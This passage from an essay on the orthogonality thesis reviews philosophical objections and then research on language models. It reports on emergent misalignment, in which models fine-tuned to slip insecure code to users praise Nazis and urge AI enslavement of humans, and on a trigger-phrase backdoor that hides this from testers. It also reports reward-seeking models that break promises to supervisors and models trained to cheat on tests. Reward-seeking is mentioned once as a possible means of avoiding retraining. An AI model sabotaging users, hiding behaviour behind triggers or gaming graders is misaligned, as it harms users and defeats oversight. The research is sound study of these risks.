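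People change their goals more easily than this. Bostrom thinks one reason may be that we don't know exactly what our final goals are. He also gives the example of people who decide to have a child and expect to love it for its own sake, although they don't yet care much about children. Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. That would make friendship and justice mere means to staying alive, which is hard to believe of someone who dies for a friend. Dung also suggests, more plausibly, that people and AI systems are so different that goals could be independent of intelligence in AI even if they aren't in us.

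### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a superintelligence would be able to question its goals. They reconstruct the usual case for danger as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses a risk of human extinction.

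They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. The first is about general intelligence, which is what people have, and a superintelligence would have more of it. The second is about instrumental intelligence. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through proves nothing. (Banks lend money and a river has two banks, but nobody can borrow money from a river.)

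Müller and Cannon then consider what happens if both premises are about general intelligence. The second premise becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could come to see that there are better ways to spend a life. A superintelligence should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Go programs already play far better than people, but are no threat because they consider nothing beyond the board. A dangerous Go program would have to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.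 They see no reason why a program that can widen the frame that far wouldn't also ask whether some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Müller and Cannon list four things a defender of the argument might say about a superintelligence, and Häggström considers each.

| What a defender might say | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
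| It could not reflect on its goals | False, since a superintelligence can do any kind of thinking that people can |
| It could reflect on them but would not | It sometimes would, though how often is unclear and may depend on its design |
| It would reflect on them but never revise them | Mostly true, except in special cases such as the ultimatum |
| It would revise them but not act on the new ones | False, since an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve |

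He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider the thought that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. Müller and Cannon's Go program could consider the thought that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the thought is false, because the number of wins is one of the things held equal. If "bad" means "reduces the total of pleasure minus suffering", the program can agree that killing everyone is bad and still not care.

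The two sides therefore agree that a superintelligence could think about ethics as well as we can. They disagree about what could make it act on its conclusions, and on this point Müller and Cannon's own examples support Häggström's view. The general gives up a battle for the sake of the war. In another of their examples, an adult lets a child win at chess because the adult cares more about the child's enjoyment than about winning. In each case, the person judges a narrower goal by a wider one, but a paperclip maximizer has no wider goal than paperclips. The philosopher Steve Petersen describes this difficulty in *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020), where he says that judging one final value against another seems to require a further standard.

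But Müller and Cannon's objection is stronger against an agent with many final goals. Someone who wants to be rich, honest and a good parent can use any two of these goals to criticize the third, and may end up with quite different priorities after enough thought. If real AI systems have a mixture of goals like ours, reflection could change those goals a great deal, though it would still have to start from a goal the system already had.

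### Is judging goals part of intelligence?

Another way to reject Häggström's reasoning is to reject the instrumental definition of intelligence. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, point out that this definition completely separates intelligence from the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. They suggest that this ability could count as a form of intelligence too. If it does, a paperclip maximizer lacks an important part of intelligence, however well it plans.

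This would make the orthogonality thesis false, but a machine that could out-plan every government would be just as dangerous if we refused to call it intelligent. Bostrom uses the instrumental sense for a similar reason. He wants to predict what systems would do, and a system can be very powerful without meeting our standards of good judgment.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more interested in what people choose to build. If developers think of intelligence as purely instrumental, they will tend to build machines that pursue any goal they are given without being able to question it. A machine that can form its own view of a goal might refuse to turn the world into paperclips, but it might also refuse an order to shut down. Whether this second kind of machine is better depends partly on how good its judgment is, and its developers would have to find that out before relying on it.

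### Moral facts that motivate

Häggström's maximizer uses the number of paperclips as its standard because it has no other. If there were objective moral facts, they might provide one. He thinks this could save Müller and Cannon's argument, but only if three disputed claims are all true:

1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
3. Any such agent that knows them will act on them (a strong form of moral internalism).

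Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it is true, the maximizer learns that turning people into paperclips is wrong and therefore stops, whatever the count in step 3. Häggström doubts that it is true, but he admits that it would defeat most of his reasoning. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a superintelligence couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that its goal would then always have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to make paperclips. He now concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal with no such condition.

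Chalmers had earlier contrasted the Kantian and Humean traditions on this point. Immanuel Kant held that a more rational being better understands what is right and is more strongly motivated to do it. Hume held that reason alone does not motivate anyone to do what is right. If Kant was right, greater intelligence might bring better goals.

Armstrong mentions a modern argument in the Kantian tradition, by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argues that every agent needs freedom and well-being in order to act, so it must claim a right to them. It can base this claim only on being an agent, so it must grant the same right to all other agents. The maximizer can reject the step from needing these things to claiming a right to them. It can want others not to interfere without claiming a right to their non-interference, just as a chess player can want the opponent not to take the queen without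 claiming a right to keep it.

A post on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) raises a further problem for the Kantian view. Even if all rational beings would converge on the same values, the convergence might apply only to beings with conscious goals and plans. A machine without conscious goals or plans might still be extremely good at getting results.

The evidence from human history is mixed. Dung cites Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported Nazi Germany. But many of them were Jewish or lived in countries at war with Germany, so they had other reasons to oppose it. Armstrong lists brilliant people with terrible aims, including Philipp Lenard, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who was an ardent Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, a microbiologist who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. These cases show that scientific talent doesn't guarantee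 good goals, but talented scientists may still tend to have better goals than other people.

Bostrom points out that a highly intelligent agent might never acquire beliefs that would motivate it. This applies to moral facts too, because the agent might lack a faculty needed to grasp them fully. Similarly, a color-blind physicist can know all about the wavelengths of light without seeing red as other people do.

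Dung thinks that even the strongest form of internalism doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be good. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give sound moral advice, but feel no motivation to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgments, perhaps because the professor uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalists would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that wouldn't make it any less dangerous.

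In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of philosophers who specialize in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 41% toward internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more practical argument, which Dung also discusses. Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to other features may depend on each other, and cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. If so, training that produces great general ability might usually produce moral ability too. Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. To refute the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that an agent needs particular goals to learn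 particular skills. Video game programs are some evidence against such a need, since developers can train them to maximize almost any score, even one earned by moving in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether the much wider range of skills that a superintelligence would need could also be learned with almost any goal.

Even a superintelligence that followed the true morality might not be good for us. Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral machine might replace us with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. As a compromise, he suggests converting almost all of the accessible universe into such matter but keeping the Milky Way for people and animals.

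### Petersen's case for an ethical superintelligence

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a reason to hope that a superintelligence would be ethical, one that doesn't depend on there being moral facts. Goals that suit people are too complicated to write directly into a program, so an AI would have to learn them, which in effect means reasoning about what its final goals should be. Petersen adds that a superintelligence would see especially clearly that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's. It might therefore take everybody's goals into account, which is close to reasoning ethically.

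Bostrom's description of software agents gives this some support. They might copy themselves, swap memories and download one another's skills, until it became hard to say where one agent ended and the next began. An agent like that might struggle to justify serving only its own goals.

But people can treat two things differently even when no sharp line separates them, as they do with day and night. Petersen's argument also applies only to an agent that has to learn a complicated goal. If developers could give a superintelligence a simple goal directly, as they do with the score in a chess program, it would not need to work out what its goal should be. The argument is therefore more relevant to AI systems that learn their values from people than to the paperclip maximizer.

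### Goals whose concepts the agent outgrows

Step 3 assumes that the maximizer knows what a paperclip is. As an agent learns more, it may stop describing the world in the terms first used to state its goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. Before it can plan, it has to decide what its old goal means in the new theory.

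De Blanc gives the example of an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the one at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc's program looks for the translation between the two corridors that best preserves what the agent would see and where each move would take it. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the squares like this:

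| Square in the new corridor | Matching square in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The agent's goal survives the change, because only the new right end matches the old one. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square instead, the same translation would give the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square a value of about 0.5. The agent would then partly value a square that didn't exist in its old model of the world. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

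An agent can avoid the problem if its goal refers only to its own inputs, as AIXI's does, because its inputs stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because we usually want an agent to change the world, and an agent with a goal about its inputs may prefer to manipulate those inputs instead.

An agent that learned better theories of the world could probably keep many of its goals. Physicists who know quantum mechanics still set thermostats and buy paperclips. But some goals depend on a theory that turns out to be false. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning objects released a substance called phlogiston, and an agent built to collect as much phlogiston as possible would eventually learn that there isn't any. Its original goal wouldn't determine what it should do next. Two equally intelligent agents could reinterpret the goal differently, one by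 collecting fuel and the other by removing oxygen from the air.

### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, uses de Blanc's problem to argue that growing intelligence tends to change an agent's goals, but not enough to give all agents the same ones. She rejects the view that all agents' final goals converge on a single point as they become more intelligent. She also rejects Arbital's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, that no goal is harder for an intelligent agent to have than any other, apart from the difficulty of achieving it.

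One of her reasons is that more intelligent agents develop more accurate concepts, and their goals have to change to fit them. The idea of a paperclip is useful to a mind at about the human level, but it might seem arbitrary to a mind that thinks in terms of deeper physics. She also argues that thinking reveals inconsistencies. For example, people who have thought a lot about personal identity are more likely to accept that an exact copy of a person matters as much as the original. But people who like such conclusions may also be more likely to study the subject, so this is weak evidence that thinking changed their values.

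Taylor's mathematical model is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Some of these statements can never be proved or disproved, so different versions of the method can end up with different probabilities for them. But each version keeps adjusting its own probabilities to make them consistent. Taylor thinks goals may be similar, in that more thought changes them but never settles them completely.

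Häggström describes the middle ground with an analogy he credits to Armstrong, in which an agent's goal is a ball that rolls over a landscape as the agent reflects. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, the landscape has one valley, and every ball ends up in it. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a ball can come to rest almost anywhere. There might also be several valleys, in which case designers would have less choice but could still decide which valley the ball started in.

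Taylor guesses that the relationship between intelligence and goals is only about three degrees from complete convergence, but admits that it isn't clear what this angle would measure. Her arguments concern which goals intelligent agents are likely to have, so they count against the strong form of the thesis much more than against Bostrom's claim about what is possible in principle. In a comment on her essay, the researcher Wei Dai adds that aligning AI with human values would be as important as ever if superintelligences end up with different values, only some of which we could accept. If Taylor is right, a paperclip maximizer might well give up paperclips, but it could then pursue a more elegant arrangement of matter that also left no room for ecosystems or humans.

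## Language models retrained to different goals

Researchers can retrain a language model and measure what happens to its aims and abilities, whereas nobody can watch a superintelligence reconsider its goals. Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, so one capable model with bad aims counts in its favor, and a statistical link between ability and aims can't refute it. If someone tested 1,000 models and found that the most capable were also the kindest, the reason might be that the companies with the most computing power spend the most on safety training. A capable but unkind model could still exist. The link would still help us guess what the next model will be like.

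### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further, on 6,000 new examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about violence, politics or AI.

The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers called for AI to enslave humanity or chose Nazi leaders as ideal dinner guests. When a user complained of boredom, one answer suggested a large dose of sleeping pills. Betley and colleagues asked eight open-ended questions many times and had another model score the answers. About 20% were harmful, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a larger set of questions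 fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

They trained other versions of the model to find the cause:

- Training on secure code produced no harmful answers, so extra training on code isn't enough to cause the effect.
- Training on the same insecure code, but with users who said they needed it for a computer security class, produced almost no harmful answers.
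- Training a model to go along with harmful requests had a different result. That model did what harmful users asked but rarely gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests.

The security-class version is the most informative, because the code was the same and only the request differed. Supplying flawed code to a class is helpful, but slipping it to an unsuspecting user sabotages that user's work. The model seems to have learned to act like the kind of assistant that would sabotage a user.

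In another version, the code was insecure only when the request contained a trigger phrase. About half of the model's answers to the unrelated questions were harmful when the phrase was included, and almost none were when it wasn't, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

The evidence on ability is less complete. GPT-4o's harmful answers were mostly fluent and to the point, but after the same training an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues retrained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice instead of code. Up to 40% of the resulting answers were harmful, and 99% were coherent. A model could still write coherently after losing some other skill, such as hard mathematics. But in one experiment the researchers left all 14 billion of a model's original parameters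 unchanged and trained only about 20,000 new ones, so the training can't have overwritten what the model had learned.

### Aims that change together

Models with much the same abilities therefore had very different aims, which supports Bostrom's thesis for systems at today's level. But the aims did not change one at a time, because when the researchers taught a model one bad habit, it picked up many others.

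Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a possible reason in 2025. They identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest in text by or about morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the model's answers more harmful. Training on a few hundred good examples reversed most of the damage. On this account, the model could already imitate such characters, and fine-tuning made it more likely to do so.

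Changing a single aim is possible but takes more work. Soligo and Turner's group trained a model to give bad medical advice and behave normally elsewhere, but only by adding a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule instead, and found no good way to teach the narrow task as well with less harm elsewhere. They also found that the harm spreads unevenly. The original model's internal activity on a question partly predicted how harmful the answer would be after retraining, so the result depends on what the model had learned earlier as well as on the new examples.

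Good behavior also spreads beyond the area in which it was trained. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added to a model's ordinary training a small number of conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 tests of deception, honesty, health advice and other behavior. When the added conversations were only about health, the model also improved on tests of deception and cheating. When they excluded health and science, its health advice still improved.

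The trained model also resisted later attempts to make it give bad medical advice, and its behavior on other subjects worsened much less than a comparison model's. However, the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may not have come from the good traits in particular. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

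These bundles are compatible with Bostrom's claim about what is possible, since an unusual combination of aims can be possible but hard to train. They weigh against the assumption that a developer can set each of a language model's aims separately. They also fit Christiano's suspicion that some goals are harder to give an agent than others, though they show this only for current training methods.

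### Learning to please the grader

Betley and colleagues chose the examples that changed their model, but reinforcement learning can change a model's aims without anyone intending it. In this training, an automatic grader scores the model's outputs, and the model may learn to pursue high scores instead of what users or developers want. Both aims lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

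Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two aims by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, while in the other's these preferences were swapped. The documents described only these preferences, never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. If each copy tends to do what it has learned the grader rewards, the model is to that extent a reward-seeker.

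To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method correctly identified each version's aim on short programming tasks. The versions are also a small example of what Bostrom's thesis allows, because they came from the same model but pursued different aims.

The researchers then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

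| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The different documents changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 for the early version and 68 for the late one. The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, and much less honest when it had learned the opposite. Across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions also sided with the grader more on average. When the documents put users in conflict with OpenAI's leaders, with no grader involved, later versions changed little.

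A simple calculation suggests why this might happen. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of training, divided equally among ten kinds of task, and each kind has its own trick for scoring well. Each trick is useful in 100 rounds, while working out what the grader wants is useful in all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, each trick is useful in only ten rounds, but working out what the grader wants is still useful in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy mathematical model, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a more general framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common.

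The o3 results don't show that intelligence itself produces reward-seeking, because the later versions were more capable but had also spent longer being graded, and the study can't separate the two. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, and Olmo's training differed from o3's, so both results can be right. Training a model directly to cheat has a clearer effect. Højmark and colleagues also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behavior shifted toward the grader's wishes by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

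### Consistent preferences and inconsistent mistakes

Another way to study a model's aims is to ask which of two outcomes it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders, so that a tendency to choose the first option wouldn't look like a preference.

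They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano and a piano to a parrot. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The researchers also fitted a formula that gives each outcome an average value, μ, and some random variation, σ:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

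Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. If the parrot is worth 2, the bicycle is worth 1 and each σ² is 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the parrot Φ(1), or 84%, of the time. The formula fitted larger models' choices better, so their preferences were closer to a single consistent ranking.

A ranking can be perfectly consistent whatever its content, as a paperclip maximizer's would be. Some of the models' rankings were troubling, such as those that put the existence of AIs above the well-being of people. More capable models also tended to have more similar preferences, but they learn from much of the same text, so this isn't good evidence that intelligence leads to particular values. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, and its political biases shrank even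 in situations outside the training. These findings all concern stated preferences, and a model that reliably picks "A" over "B" on a questionnaire may not work to bring A about.

A study of how models fail seems to point the other way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models make the same mistake consistently, as an agent with the wrong goal might, or make different mistakes each time. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

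error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always gives 14 has a mean squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that gives 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an error of 16, but all from variance. If a model gives 10 and 14 equally often, the error is 8, half from each. Hägele and colleagues call the share due to variance "error-incoherence".

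This share rose with the length of the model's reasoning on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Because harder questions need longer reasoning, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were less consistent but about as accurate. In one family of models, larger versions were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more consistent and sometimes less so, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

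The share of error due to variance can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If the total error falls from 100 to 20 and the part due to variance falls from 40 to 12, the share rises from 40% to 60%, although the answers vary less. Most of the tests also had right answers, so the mistakes may reflect the models' limited abilities more than their goals. A paperclip maximizer that chose a different bad site for its factory each time would score as highly incoherent even though its goal stayed the same.

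The two studies are compatible because one measured short choices between outcomes and the other measured success at long tasks. A chess player can want to win every game and still blunder in a different way each time. Inconsistent blunders make an agent less dangerous, since a plan with many steps fails if one step goes badly wrong. But averaging several attempts reduced the inconsistency in Hägele and colleagues' tests, so part of this protection might be easy to remove.

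### Are language models an exception?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn facts and values together from human text. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce a word like "wrong", because that is what people write. If someone asks the model to design a paperclip factory, the design will not use human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in the model's training makes that a plausible continuation.

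The paper also argues that intelligence needs values to pick out what is relevant. Chess has too many possible games to examine one by one, and real life has many more possibilities. An agent that judged every possibility by one fixed goal would never finish. According to the paper, an AI with such a goal would probably be less flexible and therefore less intelligent.

Some evidence suggests that models mix up qualities that people judge separately. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 17 sentences about good and bad deeds and made four versions of each, with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but the correlation for the open model Qwen2.5 7B was 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children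 at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water.

The researchers also added objects such as watches and clocks to the sentences and asked what the objects were worth. Qwen2.5 7B's answers correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings and at only 0.24 with the real prices. The models without public weights didn't confuse grammar with morality, but several confused price with morality.

These findings support the claim that models learn different kinds of value together, but not the claim that they need to. The mixing made the ratings worse, since the ratings of grammar and price became more accurate when Cho and colleagues reversed the part of the models' internal activity that represented morality. The amount of mixing was also almost unrelated to a model's size, so intelligence doesn't seem to require mixing.

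The argument about relevance has a similar problem. Stockfish has a single goal and copes with an enormous number of possible games by judging which moves are worth examining, and those judgments are about means. A planner whose goal was to make paperclips would also need a good sense of what matters for making them, and it could learn that from human text without adopting the writers' morals.

Betley and colleagues' experiment is the most direct evidence that a model that learned facts and values together can still have its values changed later. GPT-4o learned both from the same text, but training on 6,000 more examples changed many of its values and left it fluent and well informed. Human text also includes the speech of murderers, swindlers and tyrants, and a model has to learn how they talk in order to predict novels and history books.

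*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* is more convincing about which aims to expect. The retrained models behaved badly in recognizably human ways, such as admiring Nazis and talking about enslavement. Researchers moved the models from one set of aims found in human writing to another, which is a much smaller change than giving a model an aim that no writer ever had. The experiments therefore support the thesis for a fairly wide range of aims, but they don't show that a language model could have almost any final goal.

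### Whether "final goal" fits

The orthogonality thesis is about agents that pursue something for its own sake, and a language model may not be such an agent. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a model has acquired preferences but no drive of its own, and takes its goals from the user's prompt. The model with the trigger phrase shows why it is difficult to apply the thesis to language models. It gave harmful answers about half the time in one setting and almost never in another, and neither setting is better evidence of its true goal.

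Jan Betley now thinks the usual vocabulary for language models may be holding research back. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests describing models by their "cognitive patterns", which are internal computations that certain contexts can activate and that influence the model's actions. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others. On this view, a model could have a pattern for sabotage that is active in half of its answers without having sabotage as its final goal.

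For language models, the question behind the orthogonality thesis is whether training can change the patterns that select what a model aims at while leaving its knowledge and skills in place. The retraining experiments suggest it largely can. They don't show whether a future system, trained to pursue one objective for months at a time, would have something closer to a final goal.

Reward-seeking is the best candidate for a goal in today's models. Armstrong's test for a goal is whether a system reaches similar outcomes from different starting points, and the late version of o3 mostly kept or broke its promise depending on which it had learned the grader would reward. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further retraining. Their method can't distinguish the two, because both kinds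 of model would try to please the grader as long as it had power over them. Once it had none, a model that had sought approval only as a means would no longer have a reason to seek it.
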